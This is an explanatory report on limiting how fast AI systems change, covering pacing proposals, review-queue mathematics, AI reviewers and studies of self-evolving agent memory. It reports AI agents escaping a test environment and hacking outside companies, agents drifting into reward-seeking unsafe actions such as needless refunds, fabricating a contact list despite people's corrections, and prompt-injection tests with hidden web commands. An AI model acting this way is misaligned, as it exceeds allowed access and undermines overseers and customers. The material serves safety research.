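# Limiting how fast AI systems can change as a safety measure

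## What it means to limit the speed of change

A rate limit on an AI system restricts how much the system may change in a given time, so that people can examine one change before the next arrives. It limits how quickly the system may become more capable, but not how capable it may eventually become. Some proposals apply to a single program that rewrites its own notes, and others to the growth of the whole industry. Since the summer of 2026, the heads of several large AI companies have spoken in favour of the idea.

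### How an AI system changes

A system such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a model, a very large file of numbers called weights that determine how it turns a user's text into a reply. Developers set the weights by training, which means running vast amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights slightly at each step to improve the output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes specialist teams weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, and ordinary conversations with users don't change them.

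Fine-tuning changes a model's weights again by training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to teach it a task or correct an unwanted behavior. Developers do most fine-tuning, and some sell it as a service, but anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are free to download. A small job takes hours, while a developer's own rounds of fine-tuning take much longer.

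Other changes do not alter the weights. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. A model becomes an agent through its harness, the instructions, tools and code around it. Engineers edit a harness like any other software, so a new instruction may take minutes to write and reach every user the same day. Many agents also have a memory, a set of records that they keep between tasks and consult later. The agent changes its memory itself, in seconds, often without anyone approving the change. A lasting change that an AI system makes to its own memory, harness, code or weights is called self-modification.

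An AI system also changes when its developer replaces the model with a newer one, and everyone who relied on the old model may find different behaviour the next day. Often the company has already been using the new model internally, a stage known as internal deployment. New versions have tended to come months apart, but the gap may be shrinking. In a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected significantly riskier models "every couple of weeks" at the current pace.

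The fastest of these changes takes seconds and the slowest takes months, a difference of around a millionfold, so one rule cannot work for both. A limit of one change a week would hardly affect training but would make an agent's memory useless. Watching only the big training runs is not enough either. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) points out that if AI sped up AI research, prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning methods would improve faster too.

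AI is also doing more of the work of developing AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still chose most of the goals. If models come to help build better models, which then help build even better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Much of the recent interest in rate limits comes from fear of this process.

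### Rate limits, ceilings, pauses and access rules

OpenAI gave an early example of a rate limit when it suggested that the most advanced AI projects might one day agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models" (compute means computing power). Under such a rule, a company could still train a model of any size if it worked up to that size gradually.

A capability ceiling limits how far AI systems can advance, but not how fast they get there. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A developer could obey that ban and still advance to just short of superintelligence as fast as its chips allowed.

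*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a full pause, in which the government forbids any improvement in frontier models for a time, including models that companies use only internally. This is a rate limit of zero, but somebody has to decide when it ends. A limit above zero, by contrast, can stay in force for years while development continues within it.

Rules about who may use a system are also different from limits on how fast it can change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The order restricted access without changing the models.

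Several practical forms of rate limit come from other fields. In a staged rollout, a software company gives a new version to a small group first and widens access only if the version passes its checks. If something goes wrong, a rollback restores the earlier version. A change freeze is a set period in which nobody may change anything, though some freezes allow emergency changes. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which are rules fixed in advance that halt activity when a measure such as a fall in prices crosses a threshold. The field of AI has added a waiting period, or deployment lag, before a developer may use a new model to build more capable ones.

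Pacing, the word that has caught on in politics, here means deliberately running frontier AI development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive uses the word in roughly this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training" (Amodei, 2026). Others use it more loosely. Lifland and his co-authors count a temporary pause among their pacing options. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) counts three things as pacing: speed limits proper, limits on development inputs such as compute, and safety gates, which are standards that a developer must meet before going further. A safety gate sets no minimum time, and a company that passes quickly may continue quickly, so a gate slows development only when the tests are hard or the models are bad.

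A different weakness of input limits is that they affect speed only indirectly. They restrain capabilities research (work meant to make models more capable, as distinct from safety research or serving customers), but a better method can produce more progress with the same chips.

### The argument in premises

The case for rate limits runs roughly as follows.

1. A change to an AI system can bring in a fault that was not there before.
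2. People need time to find such faults.
3. A fault that nobody has found can compound, because later changes build on the faulty version.
4. Change already arrives faster than people can examine it, or soon will.
5. People would use the time that a limit gives them to find and mend faults, and the time would be enough to matter.

If all five hold, slowing the changes down should reduce the harm they do. Few people dispute that changes cause faults. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. That fault was easy to notice, but safety researchers worry about less obvious ones, such as a model that behaves well in testing and badly somewhere else.

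It is also hard to dispute that people need time, but how much they need varies. In the case of the crashing jobs, Claude traced the cause to a single debugging setting in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that people would have needed two or three days. If AI can do much of the checking, the case for going slower weakens, at least where people have good reason to trust the AI that checks. Anthropic's evidence on whether such trust is justified is mixed. It tested an automated reviewer on its past code changes and found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website, which is useful but means it would have missed the rest.

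Forethought adds that safeguards can fail when AI systems change quickly. Test results go out of date sooner. Outside overseers may not have time to meet before a decision goes through, and an employee who sees a company breaking its own rules may not have time to speak up.

The claim that faults compound has a modest and a dramatic version. In the modest version, a coding agent might wrongly note in its memory that a certain test always fails and is safe to skip. It then repeats the mistake in every later task, and soon other code depends on work that nobody tested. In the dramatic version, the fault is in a model that helps build its successor. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intend) could become more frequent and less understood as models build the next ones. Forethought also worries that a misaligned model might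 subtly sabotage the development process so that later models share its aims.

Critics mainly dispute the prediction of an intelligence explosion. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) rejects the idea that self-improving software will end in an autonomous, all-powerful system. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), said in June 2026 that such self-improvement was only theoretical and that a shortage of training capacity would hold it back. By September, Amodei was writing that it had begun across the industry. But the argument for rate limits does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Leicht observes that AI-assisted research could outpace institutions without one, and the example of the agent with the bad note in its memory does not involve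 one either.

The argument for limiting the speed of change depends heavily on whether change outruns review, and the published numbers are suggestive at best. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It also reports that the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A larger problem is that the two figures measure output and ability, and neither is a comparison with review capacity, the amount of change that overseers can examine properly in a given time.

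Even supporters of slowing down disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) replies that many years are needed, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible. A rate limit doesn't find faults by itself, and it achieves very little if a company spends the interval preparing a bigger jump.

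### From a six-month pause to pacing

The first proposal to reach a wide public was for a pause, which is blunter than a rate limit. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. Developers and outside experts would meanwhile write shared safety protocols. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. It also quoted OpenAI's remark about limiting the growth of compute and said the time to do so had come, so it supported a rate limit too, though its main demand was the pause.

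The pause that the open letter called for was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explained that the pause covered neither AI research in general nor systems already on the market. The Institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledged that the letter "was not heeded". Amodei still thinks that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then.

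In a research note of 24 March 2025, Forethought proposed "AI development speed limits", which are closer to a true rate limit. The note was about companies' responsible scaling policies, in which they commit to safeguards as their models grow more capable. Each company would work out how fast it could safely advance and promise to go no faster. Forethought was worried that AI would triple the pace of software progress. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability normally halves every year, at triple the pace it would halve three times in a year, falling to an eighth. Forethought allowed a company to break its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival, and ranked the measure below security, alignment and outside oversight.

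The next push came from inside the industry, when the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house research body, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. The report called for the option to slow down or pause, and for ways to verify that others had done the same. SiliconANGLE's headline overstated this as a call for a global pause. Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

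On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training and that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

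A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stressed that the statement called for preparation, not a change of speed now, and said this restraint partly explained why so many people signed. The restraint annoyed Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. He called the statement softpedalling and doubted that security measures or oversight would help once self-improvement began in earnest.

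Legislators began using the phrase within weeks. In a letter dated 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei's essay, which followed in mid-September, did ask for slower progress now. It proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*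 that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and asked why a company that was winning the race should help set its speed. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI.

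## Matching the speed of change to what people can review

An obvious way to set a rate limit is to base it on how fast people can review changes. Queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, gives a first answer. Suppose that changes to an AI system arrive at an average rate of λ per week, and that a review team can get through μ per week when it has enough to do. The team reviews changes one at a time, in order of arrival.

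Two facts are enough to work out how long a change takes to clear. By Little's law, the average number of items in a queue, L, equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time W that each one stays, so L = λW. If 8 changes arrive per week and each stays for half a week, the queue holds 4 on average. The other fact is that a new change must wait for the L changes already there and then for its own review. Each review takes 1/μ weeks on average, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Replace L with λW, solve for W, and the result is

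W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here W includes the review itself, and L includes the change that the team is working on. For a team that can review 10 changes a week, the numbers come out like this:

| Changes arriving per week | Average time to clear one | Average number pending | Possible pairs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 working day | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | half a week | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 | 36 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 | 171 |
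| 12 | grows without end | grows without end | grows without end |

Going from 8 changes a week to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the team's work but quadruples the wait. At 12, the formula no longer applies, because each week brings two more changes than the team can review, and after a year about a hundred are waiting. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a paper on governing institutions that include AI agents, calculates the backlog at each step as the previous backlog plus arrivals minus review capacity, with a minimum of zero. Even an average of exactly 10 arrivals a week is too many, because a busy week leaves changes over and the team can't compensate in a quiet week by reviewing changes that haven't arrived yet.

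The last column matters because two changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together. For example, one change might let an agent delete files, and another might tell it to keep its folders tidy. Among n pending changes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the queue. Most pairs will never interact, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones will.

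Rearranging the formula gives a rate limit. For changes to clear within W weeks on average, no more than μ − 1/W can arrive per week. To clear changes in an average of one working day, the team in the example can accept only 5 a week, half of what it could review if it were never idle.

A long queue delays changes that are reviewed before they go live. When review comes afterwards, as it often does when an agent edits its own memory, a long queue leaves faulty changes in use for longer. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with how long somebody can still undo an action without mounting costs. Suppose a company keeps backups for one week. With 8 arrivals, about one change in seven would still be waiting when its backup expired, and with 9.5, three in five would be. Under *SARC*, the company would add reviewers, send them fewer cases or block that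 kind of action.

### What the simple queue leaves out

The derivation assumed that changes arrive at random moments and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones rare. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a more general formula for people reviewing AI output. The average wait before a review starts is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × the average review time

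where ρ is the share of the team's time that the work takes up, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). With c² = 1 this agrees with the simple formula, once the review itself is added in. If every review took exactly the same time, c² would be zero, and clearing a change at 9.5 arrivals a week would take about one week instead of two. If a few changes took so long that c² rose to 4, it would take nearly five. So a team can fall badly behind with no change in its average workload.

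Rework adds to the review load. If one change in five is faulty and comes back for another review, 8 new changes a week require 10 reviews a week (8 divided by 0.8). The extra reviews turn a manageable queue into one that never stabilizes.

The averages also take time to build up. A team that starts with an empty queue and receives 9.5 changes a week may need many months to reach a backlog of 19, and until then it will seem to be coping.

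Limiting reviewers' hours protects the reviewers, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, shows that it doesn't by itself limit the backlog. If submissions grow at a compound rate and review capacity stays fixed, the share admitted to review has to shrink by the same factor. Suppose a team admits 8 changes a week out of 12 proposed, and proposals double every year. It admits two thirds of them this year, a third next year and a sixth the year after. A fixed rate limit therefore gets stricter over time, and the pressure to loosen it presumably grows too.

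### Why counting changes is not enough

Changes differ in size, novelty and how easily they can be undone, but the discussion so far has counted them all equally. A limit of eight changes a week encourages developers to pack thirty edits into each one, much as they do when a change freeze ends. Thirty edits contain 435 pairs that might interact, and if something breaks, the team has thirty possible causes to check. A routine change, such as the hundredth update to a list of opening hours, needs less attention than a new kind of change, such as the first update that lets an agent spend money. Undoing a change may also leave its effects in place. An engineer can restore an old harness in minutes but can't unsend the emails that an agent wrote under the new one.

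The size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it can do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a case from mid-2025 in which four AI agents were organising an event together. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. A reviewer who saw only this change would have seen nothing else, but every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

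The same case shows why some faults escape even careful, prompt review. Reid and his co-authors note that failures arising between agents often need time to emerge and spread, and that question-and-answer tests generally miss them. If a fault takes a month of use to appear and a new change arrives every week, four more changes will have been made by the time anyone notices, and the team must work out which of the five caused it. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't shorten that month. For faults like this, a rate limit has to leave time for use as well as for review, and the queue formula can't be used to calculate how much time for use is needed.

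If counting changes isn't enough, a regulator or company could try to measure how much each change alters the system. Lines of code are easy to count, but a thousand lines of routine tests may matter less than one line that widens an agent's permissions. Line counts also miss most of what happens when a developer trains a model.

Weight distance measures how much the weights differ between two versions of a model. The simplest way to calculate it is to subtract each old weight from the new one, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This takes little computation and gives a single number, but that number can overstate or understate how much the model's behavior has changed. Some units inside a neural network are interchangeable, so swapping two of them along with their connections changes many weights but none of the model's answers. A short round of fine-tuning may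 move the weights very little and still undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Weight distance is also zero for every change to memory or harness, and it has no clear meaning when the two versions differ in size or design.

A third measure is behavioural difference. The developer gives both versions the same set of tests and counts how often they act differently. A model can answer the same question differently twice, so this count should be compared with the count for two runs of the old version. This measure comes closest to what people care about and works for any sort of change, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose an update introduces a fault that affects one request in 10,000. A service with a million requests a day would hit the fault about a hundred times daily, but a test with 1,000 typical requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. The test would need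 around 30,000 requests to reduce that chance to 5%.

Behavioural difference looks like the best of the three for deciding how much review a change needs, as long as irreversible changes get a full review whatever the tests show.

### How fast changes arrive

Most of what is public about λ at a frontier company comes from Anthropic, where each engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. The baseline is a little unclear, since the introduction to Anthropic's report compares today's output with 2021–2025, not 2024. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any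 AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Even a fourfold rise in output per engineer would overload any team that had been using more than a quarter of its review capacity, if people review at the same pace as before. For an eightfold rise, the threshold is an eighth. Few teams can have had that much spare capacity, so where they are still releasing the code, reviewers are probably spending less time on each line or getting help from AI.

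Changes can also arrive in bursts. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Outside Anthropic, the code-hosting site GitHub received roughly a billion commits (saved sets of edits) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about fourteen times the 2025 rate.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, calls the growth in AI-written code a sign that the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He may well be right about AI progress, but the distinction matters less to reviewers, because ordinary code also takes time to read.

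### Reviewers under load

The best evidence on how reviewers are coping comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, then surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Developers reported that AI had increased the burden of review. They received more and larger pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), sometimes from authors who took little responsibility for what the AI had written. According to the interviews, the strain can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

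In the same survey, 71% of respondents agreed that they now concentrate more on higher-level matters such as a change's purpose and design, and 14% disagreed. That could be an improvement if AI does fix the small faults first. Half said that review had become less useful for learning new ways of coding, while 28% disagreed. This is more worrying because review capacity depends on people who understand the code. The survey's results are all self-reported and come from one company, with a response rate of about 9%. They show that reviewers feel the load, but not how many faults they let through because of it.

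Bartolucci and Vivo offer a reason to expect more faults to get through. In their model, each extra hour of review catches fewer errors than the one before, and some errors escape however long the reviewer looks. When the queue is long, every hour spent on one item delays all the others. A sensible reviewer therefore approves more of the low-risk-looking items without review and spends less time even on those that look risky.

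This makes it harder to set a rate limit by measuring μ. A team that goes from 10 reviews a week to 14 may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading properly, and the count of finished reviews is the same either way.

Reid and his colleagues, in a framework written for the Australian government's industry department, recommend that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. It should track how long approvals wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the system. It should also plant known errors among the items for review and count how many the reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation must slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. The framework gives no figures, so each organisation has to find its own maximum. The planted errors are the most useful part because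 they measure how much people can examine properly rather than how much they can approve.

The framework also recommends triage, with automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for the rest. This helps less than one might hope, because the easy cases never took much time to review. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a week, but 12 arrive. If automatic rules handle 60% of the arrivals, 4.8 a week still need human review. If these take twice as long as the old average, the team can review only 5 a week, and each change takes about five weeks to clear. This is still better than having no triage, in which case the queue would grow indefinitely.

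### Letting AI do the reviewing

AI that writes changes might also be able to review them. Review capacity would then grow with output, and the case for a rate limit would be much weaker. Some companies already work this way. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, instead requires human review of every change.

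The evidence for AI review is mixed so far. In the survey, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. AI review may still save time, since developers with the worst backlogs may be more likely to use it. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review AI-generated code, cites earlier work with similar results, which found that AI reviewers can reduce manual effort but may also add comments without making reviews faster.

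Bartolucci and Vivo work out when AI assistance can stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing. The assistance must reduce the total human time needed, including time spent on later repairs, and the team must use it for a large enough share of the work. If AI assistance halves the human time per change, the team that receives 12 changes a week and can review 10 must use it on more than a third of the changes. If checking the AI's comments and fixing what it missed takes as much time as the AI saves, the backlog will keep growing however widely the team uses it.

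Anthropic found in a test that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That is more encouraging than it sounds, because those bugs had already got past the engineers who wrote the code and whatever checks were in place at the time, so the reviewer would have added to what people were catching. The figure doesn't include false alarms, however, and each one takes a person time to check.

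A second reviewer adds much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose people catch half of all faults and an AI reviewer catches a third. If their mistakes are independent, a third of the faults get past both, but if the AI catches only faults that people would also catch, half do. Reid and his co-authors warn that AI judges may share errors with the systems they judge, or may be too agreeable towards them. A model trained to satisfy such a judge could also learn to exploit its blind spots.

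*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could make a harder judgement about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Other researchers would score an estimated 77%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the best of any model, while strong general models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

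With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is only just better than guessing.

Some of the errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. It also did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* reports that training on feedback from the research community can teach models to judge which ideas will have more impact, though high-impact ideas aren't necessarily safe.

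None of this measures how well AI reviews changes. A code reviewer looks for faults and can often run the code to check, whereas *TASTE* tests judgments about which idea is more promising, using people's opinions as the answer key. A poor score therefore says little about whether a model can spot a bug that crashes a website, and Anthropic's test is better evidence of that. The score is more relevant to changes that no quick test can settle, such as a new training method that might make a model more honest or merely better at seeming honest.

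People also find such questions hard. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. In the first round, the researchers had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each.

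## Agents that rewrite their memory, instructions and tools

Reviewers have the most trouble keeping up when an agent changes itself while it works, because the agent may save a new lesson after every task. Researchers have run experiments on such agents since 2025, and most have found that the agents became less safe as they gained experience, even though the underlying model's weights never changed.

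### How an agent changes itself

After each conversation, a customer-service agent that can issue refunds might record what the customer wanted, what it did and how the customer rated it, then save a short lesson from that record, such as "quick refunds earn high ratings". When the next complaint comes in, the harness searches the memory for the most similar entries and adds them to the model's input. The model usually follows their example, and the outcome becomes a new record.

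Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write this cycle as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where θ is everything about the agent that can change (its model, memory, tools and workflow), τ is the record of what it did on a task, and r is the feedback it received. The function f turns these into the next version of the agent, θ′. Designers choose f to make the agent score better on its tasks, and nothing in the formula keeps the agent as safe as it was before.

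Some agents also edit their standing instructions, which affect every later task, not just similar ones. Others write a small program, save it as a tool and reuse it, perhaps in a setting it doesn't suit.

A log that the agent never reads back can't affect what it does, and people need the log to investigate faults. A limit can instead apply to the steps after recording: how many lessons the agent saves, how soon it may use them, how many it retrieves at once, and whether an edit to its instructions or tools outlasts the task. *The Price of Safety* (2026) similarly sorts defences against malicious memories by whether they apply when the agent stores an entry, retrieves it or is about to act on it. Retrieval needs a check because it ranks entries by similarity to the task, regardless of whether they are trustworthy.

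### What happens to safety as memory builds up

Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of practice on ordinary software bugs and let it distil strategies from them. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before the practice, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, and 0.6% of the requests succeeded. When it could see these strategies, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded.

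For another test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case has an invented history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the history, but with it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the customer or the company in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The test also counts less serious actions, such as needless refunds, as unsafe. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the test measures how badly a skewed memory can mislead a model, but not how often an agent would build up such a memory.

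In a longer experiment, Shao and colleagues let an agent's memory develop by itself over 100 simulated rounds of customer service, and tested the agent with ten queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until the test at round 60, when safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. This was one run with one model, so there is nothing special about round 60. By contrast, when models trained themselves on their own data, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, which would give a monitor several chances to notice.

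In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 40-case test on eleven newer models. The two teams overlap, so this isn't a fully independent check. In customer service, ten of the eleven models did nothing unsafe without the history, and the other acted unsafely in 10% of cases. With the history, ten models acted unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases. The effect was weaker in finance, where the rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing unsafe in any of the four fields, with or without the history, so a misleading memory doesn't always lead to unsafe actions. The study doesn't explain why this model was different.

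Both teams also tested tools. The agent first built a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive file, and then received a similar task in which careless use of the tool could do damage. The original study found unsafe results in 65.5% of cases on average, and the newer models ranged from 24% to 56%. Agents did worse with other people's code. Researchers hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular software projects, and the newer models adopted between 82% and 95% of them.

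A warning in the prompt is an easy remedy, and it sometimes works very well for downloaded code. Liu and colleagues found that a safety reminder cut the share of malicious projects that Gemini 3 Pro adopted from 95% to 3%, but for ByteDance's Doubao only from 88% to 83%. Warnings about memory have been less effective. When Shao's team told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In Liu's customer-service cases, the ten affected models still behaved unsafely at least 70% of the time after a similar warning.

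### Harmless memories can do harm too

Agents can become less safe even when they learn only from harmless tasks, so having a careful reviewer remove bad examples may not prevent the problem. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven models learn only from such tasks. The success rate of harmful requests rose for all seven models, in both web browsing and simulated household work. In web browsing, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

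A longer prompt can confuse a model whatever it contains, so the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, compared with 51% when it used memories it had gathered as it worked. The memories themselves were evidently the cause. Zhao and colleagues think this is because memories of completed tasks show how to get things done but rarely when to refuse. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

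When the agents updated their memories during use, the success rate of harmful requests rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. Safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. Memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of tests. In *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, agents that had learned from experience failed 43.9% of the selected safety tests, while the same agents without that experience failed none. But the researchers had searched for sequences of events that would produce this contrast. The difference remained but was much smaller across all the candidate tests they had generated, where the experienced agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 times (24%).

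There is also evidence that agents can become more resistant to attack by rewriting their own instructions. Liu and colleagues let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source harness, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some of the agents rewrote the file that holds their standing instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked each model with 30 web pages containing hidden commands. The attacks succeeded less often than before the rewrite for all four models, falling from 53% to 33% for the weakest and from 3% to 0% for the strongest (a difference of one attack). Moltbook happened to have many posts about security (34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness), so the agents had in effect been reading a lot of security advice. A rate limit would have slowed this improvement too.

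### The ratchet problem

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues that restoring an agent's old instructions after a bad edit may come too late. It divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later safety training, its description of itself, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights. People can easily read and restore the self-description. They can also read the memory, but it is harder to tell how much each entry will influence the agent. Changes to the weights are the hardest to inspect.

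Tallam gives each layer a rough score for how difficult it is to govern:

load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, the self-description scores only 0.02, although it changes most often, because people can see and reverse the changes. Memory scores 0.61 and changes to weights score 0.90. The inputs are guesses, so the formula doesn't measure anything yet, but it does show that halving the rate at which an agent changes its memory halves the load, and so does making those changes much easier to undo.

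The ratchet arises because the layers affect each other. A new self-description changes what the agent does and therefore what it remembers. Restoring the old description doesn't remove those memories. Tallam tested this by changing an agent's self-description from careful to brisk and decisive, then letting it build up memories. Another model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the new style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change. When Tallam restored the description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained (3.4 of 5 points).

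This evidence is thin because it comes from only five test tasks and one family of models. Users also kept rewarding speed and confidence during the memory phase, so the same memories might have made any agent brisk, whatever its self-description. A follow-up with two other models also found that most of the difference remained after the old description was restored. But the memory in the follow-up was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the changed description, and Tallam concedes that the extra text alone might explain the result. Neither test made the obvious comparison of restoring the old description and clearing the memory as well.

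Still, the practical advice seems right even if the 68% doesn't hold up. Suppose a company checks its agents' instructions every day but their memories once a month. A bad instruction that lasts for one day can leave behind memories that steer the agent for another month. The daily check then gives much less protection than it appears to, because the slowest review determines how long the company is exposed. One remedy is to label each memory with the version of the instructions in use when the agent saved it. If engineers withdraw a version, they can then delete every memory saved under it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that attach the source, version and time to each entry in this way.

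### Limits on what an agent may keep

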